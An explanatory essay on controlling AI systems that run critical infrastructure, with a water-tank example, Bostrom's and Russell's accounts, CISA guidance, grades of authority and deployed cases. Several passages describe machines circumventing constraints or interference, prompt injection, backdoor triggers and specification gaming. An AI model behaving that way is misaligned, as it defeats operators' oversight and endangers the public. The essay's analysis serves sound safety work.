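# The control problem for AI in critical infrastructure

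## What the control problem means when AI runs infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot go long without, such as electricity, drinking water and transport, and the industrial plants behind them. An operator is an organisation that runs one of these services, and control-room staff are its people on duty. Operators increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, advise staff and, in some cases, control equipment directly. The control problem is the question of how to ensure that an AI system acts safely, reliably and as the people responsible for it intend. The phrase is best known from writing about hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people, but the same question arises for software that sets the speed of a pump, though several of the answers are different.

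### One control loop, from the sensor to the control room

Operational technology, or OT, refers to the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries it out. This changes the physical process, and the sensor measures again.

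Take a water tank with a floor area of 50 square metres. Customers draw 4 cubic metres a minute from it, a pump refills it, and the level must stay between 3 and 10 metres. Above that range the tank may overflow; below it customers may lose their supply. The range is the tank's safe set, meaning the physical states in which the process must stay. If the pump delivers q cubic metres a minute, the level h, in metres, changes at the rate

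dh/dt = (q − 4) / 50 metres per minute.

At q = 4 the level stays constant. With the pump off it falls 8 centimetres a minute, so even a tank filled to 10 metres reaches its lower limit after 87.5 minutes.

In a conventional installation, a programmable logic controller (a small industrial computer) runs this loop with a fixed rule that an engineer wrote. A supervisory system sits above the controller. For dispersed assets such as pipelines and water networks, this is usually SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from many sites, displays them to control-room staff and sends new set points to the local controllers. In NIST's example, the control centre polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds. Loops can nest, with one supplying the set point for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

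Some processes also have a safety instrumented system, which uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that it would still work if those controls failed. Some newer products combine the two, which lets them exchange information but makes them less separate. NIST associates safety instrumented systems mainly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. On the tank, a separately wired float switch that turns the pump off at a high level would serve a similar purpose. It would prevent an overflow but wouldn't respond to a falling level, which requires turning the pump on.

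Suppose the operator lets an AI system choose q. The AI might replace the fixed rule in the local controller, or run in the supervisory system and send the controller new set points. Either way, the operator has given the AI authority, meaning it may do certain things without a person's approval.

### Predictors, learned controllers and agents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies from seven countries mapped AI onto these layers in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They use the Purdue model, a standard scheme that numbers the layers from 0, the field devices, to 5, the corporate network. Predictive models typically work in layers 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to text, typically work in the business layers above, sometimes on data exported from the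 plant.

A predictive model uses past data to estimate things like tomorrow's demand or the chance that a bearing will fail. It takes no action, so its errors do harm only when a person or another system relies on it. If a model forecasts that 3 cubic metres a minute will be drawn from a tank, the true draw is 4, and the pump matches the forecast, the water level falls by 2 centimetres a minute. From 6.5 metres, it would take almost three hours to reach the lower limit, which is plenty of time for someone to notice.

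In reinforcement learning, the designer of a controller supplies a reward for each step and a discount factor γ, and the algorithm looks for a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, that maximises the expected value of the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … (Russell, 2022, *If We Succeed*). The algorithm tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and updates its estimates of which states or actions are worth most. For the tank, the reward might subtract the cost of electricity at each step and a large penalty whenever the level leaves the safe set. Nobody writes the pumping rule, which results from the reward and the situations that occurred in training.

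An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, and developers often build agents on large language models. An agent controlling the tank might read the maintenance log, the electricity price and a supervisor's typed request, then call a tool that writes a new set point. This means many inputs besides the level reading can influence it, including text that an attacker has planted to redirect it, which is called prompt injection. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, chiefly because they can fabricate plausible but false information. That judgement dates from December 2025 and rests partly on reliability, which may improve in newer models. The same guidance also lists concerns that have more to do with the setting than the model, such as the strict timing that some control processes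 require.

These differences affect how far an operator can test a system. Kelsey Collington and colleagues, writing for BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, discuss a related use, machine learning for the cyber defence of infrastructure. They suggest that a decision tree running offline on an isolated copy of the data may need different tests from a reinforcement-learning model running online in the live system. They also report that many in the field regard non-deterministic behaviour as one of the greatest barriers to deployment. The term "non-deterministic" covers several things. A trained network whose parameters stay fixed will normally return the same output for the same input, even if that output was hard to predict. Language models usually include deliberate randomness. A controller that keeps learning in service changes over time, so earlier test results may no longer describe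 it.

### The general problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the control problem in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), starting from the principal-agent problem in economics. John Danaher, summarising the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a busy house buyer (the principal) who hires an agent to view houses and negotiate. The agent wants the fee, will never live in the house, and, unlike the buyer, knows how many viewings took place. Bostrom finds the same problem twice in the making of an advanced AI. Sponsors have to get their engineers to do the job they are paying for, which is a familiar problem. The engineers then have to get the AI to pursue the goals they intend, even after it has passed some threshold of intelligence and competence. Bostrom calls this second task the control problem.

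Bostrom sorts remedies for the control problem into two families. Capability control, as Danaher defines it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), limits what the AI can do so that it poses no threat whatever its motivations. Developers can restrict its inputs and outputs ("boxing"), run it on slow hardware or narrow data, or install tripwires that shut it down if it exceeds a set limit. Motivation selection tries to give the AI goals that suit people. Bostrom thought developers would need to have either kind in place before the AI became superintelligent, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

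The computer scientist Stuart Russell attributes the control problem to the objectives people give machines. He says almost all AI follows a "standard model" in which people define a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Outside a laboratory or a board game, he argues, people have very little chance of specifying that objective completely and correctly. A competent machine will then pursue what they wrote instead of what they meant, and a sufficiently capable one will take steps to stop anyone from interfering. In this argument, the machine has no interests of its own and need not be malicious or conscious.

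Russell's remedy in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a machine that starts out uncertain about the objective and learns about it from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. Acting without asking yields 2 on average, while deferring to a person who can tell which case holds and switches the machine off in the bad one yields 6. More generally, if u is the action's unknown worth, the expected value of deferring is E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than E[u], the expected value of acting, or 0, the value of being off. The argument depends on the person judging correctly.

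Some readers thought Bostrom made the control problem seem harder than it is. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, quotes two of them. Brian Clegg wanted more attention to the ways people can switch an AI off, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. Kevin Kelly expected people simply to reprogram an AI that disappointed them. Whatever the merits of these replies against a superintelligence, both have practical problems in infrastructure. The AI may be helping to run the power station, and the operator may be unable to reprogram a model it bought.

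### The supervisor's side, and two words that need separating

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automated system to grow complacent and defer to it. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is the classic account. Bostrom's control problem concerns the machine's goals rather than the supervisor's attention. An infrastructure operator faces both problems, and a remedy for Bostrom's, such as asking staff to approve every pump command, can make complacency worse.

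People also tend to confuse "oversight" with "control", in regulation as much as in conversation. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) limits "control" to technical and operational measures that work before or during operation to prevent a failure. It uses "oversight" for policy and governance or for review after the event, which usually helps to detect and repair failures and gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. On the tank, the float switch is control. So is a rule that staff must approve each change of pump speed, provided they have the time and knowledge to refuse one. A monthly review of the AI's log is oversight. So is an alarm for odd readings, which can help prevent a failure only if staff have some means of acting on it.

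Whether a person oversees a system or is part of it depends partly on how managers describe the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a quality inspector on an automated production line, who could be described as overseeing the line from outside or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. They are less flexible about what control requires. Designers need a known system, sufficient feedback, and limits they can state in advance; otherwise a person has to judge in real time what to allow. If the context changes or nobody has bounded the scope of action, they argue, it becomes impossible to design controls that limit failures.

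### What changes for an operator

An operator meets those conditions better than most users of AI do. Water obeys conservation of mass, so the equation for the tank will still hold next year. The limits of 3 and 10 metres are written down, and a simple device can check them whatever method produced the command. The advantage shrinks as systems grow. NIST notes that preset algorithms can often handle simple control functions, but something as complex as air traffic control needs people to make sure each action serves the system's larger objectives.

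In another respect, the operator is worse placed than Bostrom's engineers, who build the AI they worry about. In OT, vendors usually make the software changes. Support usually comes from a single vendor, and an operator can lose it by installing third-party software without that vendor's approval. Equipment stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office computers. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, as CISA points out, and may need an internet connection to work. An operator can keep full control of the design by developing its own model, but one that buys a finished product will often have to ask someone else to change a reward function it dislikes.

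Motivation selection therefore falls mostly to the vendor, and perhaps to another company that trained the underlying model. The operator mostly has capability control. It can decide which commands the AI may issue, within what range, and which safeguards sit between the AI and the pump. It can also negotiate terms with the vendor. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that specify when the operator can disable AI features, and they want vendors to disclose any sign that a product gives improper advice or takes inappropriate action. This relationship is an example of Bostrom's first and more familiar principal-agent problem, with the vendor as the agent.

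When AI runs infrastructure, its mistakes have physical effects, which changes the balance between control and oversight. Manheim and Homewood give bank fraud as an example of a mistake that can be corrected later, because a bank that catches the fraud in time can reverse the transaction. A flood can't be reversed. Failures also spread from one system to another. NIST describes how the loss of one microwave communications link could take a large generating unit offline, then cut power at a substation, and end in a blackout that affects refineries and water treatment. Reviewing a failure afterward still helps the operator learn, but preventing it matters much more.

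Stopping a system also has consequences. Rebooting a faulty component is routine in an office but often unacceptable in operational technology (OT), where operators must schedule outages days or weeks ahead. If the pump stops along with the AI, the level starts to fall at once, so switching the AI off is safe only when a conventional controller or a manual procedure takes over the pumping. Russell's argument for deference still holds, because the same inequality applies when "off" has a value other than zero, but the person at the switch has to know that value.

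### What stays the same

An objective with written limits can still be incomplete. Suppose the AI minimises the cost of electricity subject to the limits of 3 and 10 metres, and finds that pumping against a lower level is cheaper. It may hold the tank at 3.2 metres. That satisfies every written rule, but if the pump then failed, the staff would have two and a half minutes before the level left the safe set. Everyone at the utility knew that a reserve mattered, but the instructions did not include one. Control theorists also minimise cost functions, as Russell observes, so a conventional optimising controller with the same instructions could make the same choice without any machine learning.

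Unfamiliar conditions are also a hazard. Engineers call a difference between the conditions in training and those in use a distribution shift. If the training data contain only draws near 4 cubic metres a minute and a heatwave pushes the draw to 8, a pump setting that used to hold the level steady now lets it fall 8 centimetres a minute. The learned relation between the time of day and the right pump speed no longer holds, even though the physics is the same. CISA lists a similar effect, which it calls model drift, and adds that the operator's own changes to a process can cause it.

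Staff who cannot follow how a model reached its decision will also struggle to diagnose errors or audit the system, and CISA and its partners leave open whether current tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate in operational technology. This opacity is less of a problem with the tank, because staff can judge a pump command by its effect on the level without knowing the reasons behind it. Commands whose effects appear hours later or in another part of the network are harder to judge.

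### Bailey's statement of the problem

In the HSToday column *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University explicitly applies the control problem to infrastructure. He defines the problem as how to keep AI systems safe, reliable and aligned with human intentions, and calls it "not just theoretical, but urgently practical" for infrastructure. Older automation followed fixed rules, such as opening a given circuit when demand spikes, whereas a learned model acts on correlations that even its designers may not fully understand. Bailey imagines a model balancing load on an electricity grid during an unprecedented heatwave, or while an attacker feeds it false data. It calculates that cutting off a region is optimal, and the cut sets off a cascade of failures. Bailey thinks perfect control is unattainable and the goal should be resilience,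 which means operators should expect the AI to make mistakes and build the system to limit the damage and recover quickly.

The grid example is hypothetical. The column's real cases are the Texas power crisis of 2021, in which Bailey acknowledges AI was not the central cause, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved conventional automation that the pilots did not understand well enough. Neither shows a learning system losing control of infrastructure. Bailey also writes that utilities' models already determine how power is routed across thousands of substations. CISA's examples of AI in operational technology are more modest. They are mostly fault detection, maintenance forecasts and recommendations to staff, with some load balancing in local controllers. "Urgently practical" fairly describes the decisions operators now face, but the accidents in the column give it less support.

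How well the analogy with the general control problem holds depends on the kind of AI. For Bostrom and Russell, the hardest feature of the problem is strategic, in that a capable enough machine could work around whatever constrains it. A reinforcement-learning controller whose only output is one pump speed has no way to do this, and a float switch on a separate circuit will stop an overflow regardless of how the controller arrived at its command. By contrast, a language-model agent on the supervisory network can read instructions, write code and call tools, and one of those tools might give it access to the alarm settings. The analogy holds better as the AI becomes more general and its authority wider. The importance of the plant has little effect on the analogy, although it does determine how serious a failure would be.

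Resilience fits infrastructure better than it fits Bostrom's case, because recovery requires that someone can still respond after the first failure, and Bostrom does not assume this with a superintelligence. A water utility that loses a pump can usually repair it, investigate and change the design. A quick recovery helps people who live below a dam or beside a chemical plant much less, so operators there need limits that hold the first time. Bailey may also be too pessimistic about narrow systems. As long as the tank's pump can add water faster than it is drawn out and the level sensor is accurate, a simple rule that overrides the AI near 3 and near 10 metres will keep the water level within that range.

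## Where AI already acts, and deciding how much authority to give it

A simple override can keep the tank within its range, but only if someone has installed it between the AI and the pump. Operators can't do that for an AI they don't know they have, so they first need an inventory. CISA and its partners ask operators to list every AI component in their OT and every other component that relies on one, and to log inputs and outputs.

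### Making the inventory

CISA lists uses of AI by layer of the Purdue model. Field devices in layer 0 supply data for training models. In layer 1, some local controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. Models in layer 2 check supervisory system data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff. Models in layer 3 predict maintenance needs from a site's historical records or recommend actions. Language models and agents belong mostly to the business layers above. CISA describes these uses as "established and potential", so the list can help an operator decide where to look for AI, but it is not a survey of what utilities have installed.

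Operators can easily overlook AI that came inside a device. For example, vendors already build in models that predict how grid frequency will behave, and according to the guidance, devices will also help to engineer and modify the controls themselves. Even an ordinary forecast has authority if a conventional rule sets a pump's speed to match it, because nobody approves that speed. The layer number only indicates where the software runs, so someone has to trace the path from its output to the actuator to find out how much authority it has.

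On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI in their operations by 16 November, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and say what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

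The commission's order lists hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" as risks to the safety and reliability of infrastructure. The uses that utilities and regulators named at the time were more modest than those risks might suggest. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, mentioned customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment trouble. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation, and National Grid has a system that helps free up grid capacity for large new customers. None of these examples involves opening or closing a breaker. But a heading such as "outage management" could cover either a map on a screen or a program that switches lines, and the kind of model doesn't show which. An inventory meant for control also needs a column for what each system may do without a person's approval.

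### Four grades of authority

That column can hold one of four entries.

| Grade | What the AI may do | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offer a forecast or recommendation; a person decides and issues any command | The screen shows a suggested pump speed, and staff enter that speed or another |
| Action after approval | Prepare a specific command that takes effect only when a person accepts it | Staff accept the suggested speed, and the software sends it to the pump |
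| Autonomous action within limits | Issue commands without approval, inside bounds that something other than the AI enforces | The AI sets the speed, and a separate device overrides it near 3 and 10 metres |
| Autonomous action without a separate limit | Issue commands without approval and with nothing outside the AI to block them | The AI sets the speed, and only its own training keeps the level in range |

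In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) classify AI control by the person's role. People may approve each action ("in the loop"), watch and intervene ("on the loop"), set the goals and limits ("in command"), or take no routine part. Even in the last mode, the AI works within predefined safety constraints and has a fallback. They suggest full automation for stabilising a grid within milliseconds, supervision for steady operation, and prior approval for restoring service or reconfiguring a network. A single installation may need several modes at once or have to switch between them.

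Autonomy within limits can mean very different things, depending on how tight the limits are. Suppose the AI may choose any pump speed and wrongly stops the pump when the tank is at 5 metres. The level reaches 3 metres in 25 minutes. If the operator restricts the AI to speeds between 3 and 5 cubic metres a minute, its worst command at normal demand moves the level by 2 centimetres a minute, and staff have 100 minutes to notice. But if a heatwave raises demand to 8 cubic metres a minute, the restriction prevents the AI from pumping more than 5. The level then falls 6 centimetres a minute, and a person or another controller has about 33 minutes to raise the speed.

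### Advice in grid control rooms

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a tool that advises staff on congestion. New solar parks are pushing parts of its 110-kilovolt network towards their limits, and staff can often relieve an overloaded line at little cost by reconfiguring substations, which changes the paths the current takes. The number of possible combinations makes this difficult, even in a pilot area with nine controllable substations. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes how the software calculates the flows for each relevant configuration at each step of the next day, including the flows after a component fails. The software then searches for daily schedules that balance lower loading against fewer switching actions, and staff compare these on a dashboard and choose one. Relatively simple schedules often cut the loading of congested lines by 10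 to 20 per cent.

The fallback is easy because staff can ignore the tool and keep the configuration they already use. It is less clear how far the tool counts as AI. The paper lists artificial intelligence among its keywords, but the first version uses search and optimisation, and the paper mentions machine learning only as a possible way to make the tool faster.

Other grid tools are at an earlier stage. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found that network-topology software was promising in trials but was still used only in test environments or for modest control-room support. In Germany, three large distribution operators were evaluating an AI assistant for grid control in 2025, according to the science news service idw. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes the first AI-based tools in transmission control rooms, including GridOptions, as still in "assistance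 mode", with recommendations going only from the software to the staff.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of AI directly operating equipment comes from a chemical plant run by ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company. The plant uses a reinforcement-learning controller on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Two valves regulate the liquid level and the use of waste heat and steam. Staff had been adjusting them by hand because the plant's conventional controllers could not compensate for changes in the weather.

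Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the vendor's account, describes how the AI's authority grew. The algorithm first learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then refined the resulting controller, and staff typed its proposed valve settings into the control system themselves. The AI moved the valves directly only after that, in a first run that lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, a revised version ran for almost a year, and the two companies announced its formal adoption in March 2023. According to Yokogawa's later account, it is still in routine use.

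The companies' joint announcement, Yokogawa (2023), reports that the plant used 40 per cent less steam under AI control than when people operated the valves by hand, and that it ran stably while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. This doesn't show how the AI would compare with a better conventional controller, although the plant had tried and failed to automate the valves conventionally.

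The AI keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the plant has its own safety instrumentation. A manager explained that staff can stop the AI and return to the normal control system if things go wrong. During the first 35 days, several staff phoned to ask whether they should stop it, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. Under the normal system, however, an experienced person made frequent corrections to these two valves, so the fallback depends on a skill that staff now practise less.

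The closest example of action after approval also comes from Yokkaichi, during the weeks when staff entered the AI's settings by hand. Strictly speaking, the AI was still only giving advice, since staff issued the commands. Requiring approval suits a trial because each setting that staff reject points the engineers to a possible fault. In permanent use, someone would have to approve settings all day.

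### The Swiss autopilot

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, went from using software for advice to letting it act autonomously, with no documented stage of approvals in between. Generation and consumption must match at all times to hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they drift apart, Swissgrid activates control energy, which is an increase or decrease in output that it buys on a market. Its in-house software, the Optimizer Autopilot, forecasts how much the grid will need and activates the cheapest suitable offers.

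Staff were sceptical of the early version of Swissgrid's AI system, which only gave recommendations, and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Steiner writes in a company blog post, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, that Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control room and get the system used more. The team then made the system automatic between January and May 2025. Swissgrid (2026) credits it with saving around 20 million euros in control-energy costs that year, and says it acts automatically only "up to a certain threshold".

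The AI has taken over a job that people used to do by hand, with faster automatic reserves still behind it. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the company draws first on its manual reserves and keeps the automatic ones for critical situations. Staff regularly check the results. The company's accounts give neither the threshold nor the procedure for a failure of the AI, the two facts another operator would most need before copying the system. They also describe the software both as being in productive operation and as a successful "pilot application". This can fairly be called early operation, since there is a year's financial result but little public evidence about safety.

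### Cooling plants, turbines and boilers

Cooling systems were some of the first machinery that reinforcement learning controlled. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, describes live experiments at two sites, with energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 9 per cent saving was at a university campus and the 13 per cent saving at a mixed-use commercial building, both measured against Trane's own rule-based controllers. Comfort stayed within its limits about as often as before.

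The controller in these trials used a model to predict the effect of each possible action and kept a margin between the prediction and the limit. If no action looked safe, the old controller took over. According to the survey, the margin guarantees the limits only if the prediction model is right. This makes the margin a weaker safeguard than the tank's float switch. The survey describes the trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

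Sources disagree about whether Google uses reinforcement learning to cool its data centres. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes the cooling controller as a reinforcement-learning system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and selects the settings with the lowest predicted energy use, subject to safety constraints. The economics survey does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. For an operator, the label matters less than whether the software can change the chiller settings without a person's approval.

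The same review lists AI tuning on four gas turbines, intended to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions, and a system called DeepThermal that improved combustion at four large coal-fired power plants in China. These power stations are closer to critical infrastructure than office buildings are. However, the number of installations does not show how much authority the AI has, because boiler software can either advise staff or adjust the air supply itself.

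None of these cases shows an AI acting autonomously without a separate limit. Companies have little reason to advertise such an arrangement, so its absence from published accounts is weak evidence that nobody has one. A company may also end up with one by accident. If the tank's override reads the same level sensor as the AI and the sensor sticks at 6 metres, neither will react as the tank empties, even though the inventory lists a limit.

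### Is the problem practical yet?

Bailey calls the control problem "urgently practical", and the evidence supports "practical" more strongly than "urgent". A chemical plant and a national grid company let software act on real equipment or reserves without asking a person each time. Both had to decide how far to trust it, what safeguards to put around it and who could turn it off, which is the control problem on a small scale. None of the accounts reports an accident, but most come from the companies that built or bought the systems, and operators seldom publish a trial that went badly.

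Most infrastructure AI probably only gives advice, as in CISA's examples, the uses named in New York and most of the tools in grid control rooms. One could object that a person therefore still makes every decision that matters. But the Swiss case shows how quickly managers can turn an advisory tool into one that acts. This took no new kind of AI, only a connection between a recommendation and the system that carries it out. An operator that sets limits while the tool is still advisory can do so without a deadline. The objection still holds in some cases, because not every advisory tool is becoming autonomous. TenneT's tool works a day ahead, when staff have time to choose, and its designers deliberately left the choice to them.

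A sceptic could also argue that human attackers are the larger danger. Attackers cut power to Ukrainian cities in 2015 and 2016, whereas the deployments above have led to savings and some worried phone calls. A person who wants a blackout will look for the most damaging command, which a pump controller usually won't issue by mistake. It is sensible for a utility with poorly protected remote access to fix that first.

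An attacker can work through the AI itself. Sharma and Pursiainen describe models with hidden backdoors that appear to function normally until a trigger activates them, and they note that AI enlarges the attack surface even as it helps defenders detect intrusions. How much an attacker gains by capturing an AI depends on the authority the operator gave it. If the AI only advises staff, the attacker can make it display a false recommendation, which staff may catch, but if it controls equipment, the attacker can use it to move a valve. Tight limits and a separate override reduce the damage from a bad command, whether it began with an intruder or a training error. Security and control compete for the same budget, but they need much of the same equipment.

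### How long a person has to approve an action

Human approval is possible only if a person can give it before harm occurs. We assume a person needs two minutes to notice a proposal, check it against the other displays and accept it. The physical values in the first two cases below are also assumptions, but the answers differ so much that the exact numbers rarely matter.

A grid's frequency falls when generation suddenly drops below demand. In the first moments, before any reserve responds, it falls at roughly

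df/dt = −(ΔP/S) × f₀ / 2H,

where ΔP/S is the lost share of generation, f₀ is the normal frequency and H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply full power from their own motion. With a tenth of generation lost, a normal frequency of 50 hertz and H equal to 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz a second. It reaches 49 hertz, a level at which automatic relays may start to disconnect customers, in 1.6 seconds. Nobody can approve anything in that time. Sharma and Pursiainen make the same point about preventing cascading electrical failures, where they consider people "physically too slow to act".

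An overloaded line gives people longer, because metal takes time to heat. The temperature rise that a line eventually reaches grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line carries 80 per cent of its rated current when a neighbouring line fails and pushes it to 120 per cent. Relative to the permitted rise, it starts at 0.8² = 0.64 and heads for 1.2² = 1.44. If the line's thermal time constant, which measures how quickly it warms, is 10 minutes, it reaches the permitted rise after

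10 × ln[(1.44 − 0.64) / (1.44 − 1)] ≈ 6 minutes.

A two-minute approval leaves four minutes for the remedy to take effect. If the current jumps to 150 per cent, the same calculation gives two and a half minutes in total, so approval would leave only 30 seconds, which may not be enough. The right grade of authority therefore depends on how severe the overload is. An operator could require approval for mild overloads and let an automatic scheme handle severe ones.

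For day-ahead scheduling, TenneT's staff analyse the grid's security the evening before, and Viebahn and colleagues consider a wait of about an hour for the software's recommendations acceptable, so two more minutes for approval would make no difference. But a person can approve a schedule in two minutes only if they have already done most of the thinking. Staff had to understand each unfamiliar schedule before they could use it, and a new set every day threatened to overload them. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which TenneT could update about once a month after going through new strategies with the staff.

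### The advice to keep a person in the loop

CISA and its partners tell operators to "limit active control" of operational technology by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and latency. They warn that problems with an active system can escalate before staff notice. If an AI does update control logic, they recommend that a safety threshold, a different sensor or a change of state trigger human involvement. They also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and to ask at the outset whether an established technology would meet the need.

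Speed is the most familiar argument for giving AI more authority, but it favours AI only when a decision is both too fast for a person and too complicated for a fixed rule. The frequency example shows that speed matters, but this is mainly an argument for automation, which infrastructure had long before machine learning. A relay that disconnects load at a fixed frequency is faster than a person and easier to test than a neural network. The AI may also cause some of the latency described in the guidance, since a model may be too slow for the control loop, especially if it runs in the cloud.

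Complexity is a better reason to let AI act without approval. The Yokkaichi plant had already tried conventional control on its two valves, and its staff say one person cannot operate both at the same time. Swissgrid says the real-time choice between reserves is too complex for people to analyse. If that is right, requiring approval would add less safety than it appears to, because staff would be accepting proposals they had no time to examine. People could instead set limits on the AI's actions in advance, when they do have time, and have a separate device enforce them.

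Operators also have fewer experienced people to call on. ENEOS Materials mentioned the retirement of skilled staff when it adopted the AI, and Swissgrid wanted to relieve control-room staff who had hardly any time for manual analysis. These pressures are real but are a poor reason to accept a weak fallback. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills needed when it fails. A company that automates because its experts are leaving may have nobody on shift a few years later who can do the job by hand. A shortage of experienced staff supports more autonomy only if the operator also pays for training or for a conventional controller that needs no expert.

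The guidance recommends limiting active control rather than forbidding it, and Yokkaichi seems to fit that recommendation: the AI controls only two valves, and the plant had a long trial in stages, separate safety equipment and a way to switch back. Autonomy is easiest to defend where human approval would come too late or add nothing, where the worst command within the limits leaves time to recover, and where the fallback works without the AI. The restricted pump meets the last two criteria. It doesn't clearly meet the first, since staff have well over an hour in normal conditions and could approve a new speed a few times a shift. The savings from continuous adjustment might still justify autonomy, but then the operator should call it a decision about cost.

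### What the law requires now

The joint guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal obligations. The profile that NIST plans for AI in critical infrastructure would also be voluntary. International standards bodies have published documents on using AI in safety functions and on keeping AI systems controllable. These can be more precise than legislation, but operators generally have to follow them only if a regulator or contract requires it.

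New York's order requires the utilities it covers to disclose what AI they use and how they govern it. The reported terms do not set a maximum grade of authority or prescribe a fallback, although the commission could go further once it has compared the utilities' procedures with governance frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a component whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. The Act requires documentation, robustness, monitoring after release and incident reporting for these systems. It permits fully automated operation, but people must be able to oversee the system, and where relevant the system must have built-in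 constraints that it cannot itself override.

Those duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by name, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety legislation (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An operator that installs a controller now will probably still be running it when the rules take effect, so it makes sense to buy one that can meet them.

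The definition will also leave out some systems that matter. Software that chooses the cheapest control energy may count as a cost optimiser instead of a safety component, even though a bad enough choice could unbalance the grid. The two clearest cases of autonomous operation are also outside the Union, in Japan and Switzerland.

Older rules on industrial safety, reliable supply and cybersecurity apply in the meantime, whatever software issues the command. CISA and its partners expect operators to include AI in their existing risk assessments, and add that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure already has to satisfy. If a function needs safety certification that the AI can't obtain, the operator can't give the AI authority over it and has to use a certified conventional system.

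## Choosing the safety properties and setting their targets

To find out whether a function needs certified equipment, an operator has to write down the safety properties, which are the conditions the process must meet, and a target for how often each may be violated. For example, one property might be that the level in a tank stays between 3 and 10 metres, with a target of leaving that range at most once in 100 years.

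An AI system can do what its operator intended and still be unsafe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI developers for treating a system that meets its intent as safe. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car has to move into the correct lane for its next turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could always reach the correct lane and still cause crashes. Similarly, a water company may want its tank refilled quickly at night, and an AI that does this could cut the pressure at a hospital on the same main. The list of safety properties therefore has to start from the harm that could occur even if the AI follows its instructions perfectly.

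### Nine properties and how to measure them

| Property | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the safe set | The process stays within its physical limits | Probability of leaving the limits in a stated period |
| Availability | The service is there when people need it | Share of time in service; number and length of interruptions |
| Timeliness | An action takes effect before it is too late | Longest delay from sensor reading to physical effect, compared with the time available |
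| Predictability | Staff and engineers can tell in advance what the AI will do | Spread of outputs for identical inputs; largest change in output after a small change in input |
| Robustness to distribution shift | The AI still works in conditions unlike its training | Failure rate in each named unusual condition |
| Resistance to manipulation | An attacker cannot steer the AI into causing harm | Worst effect an attacker with stated access can produce |
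| Graceful degradation | A fault reduces performance in steps instead of ending it | Share of the service left after each fault, and for how long |
| Ability to be overridden | A person or another device can take control at any time | Time from the decision to an effective takeover; share of drills that succeed |
| Traceability | Records show what the AI read, decided and did | Share of sampled commands an investigator can reconstruct |

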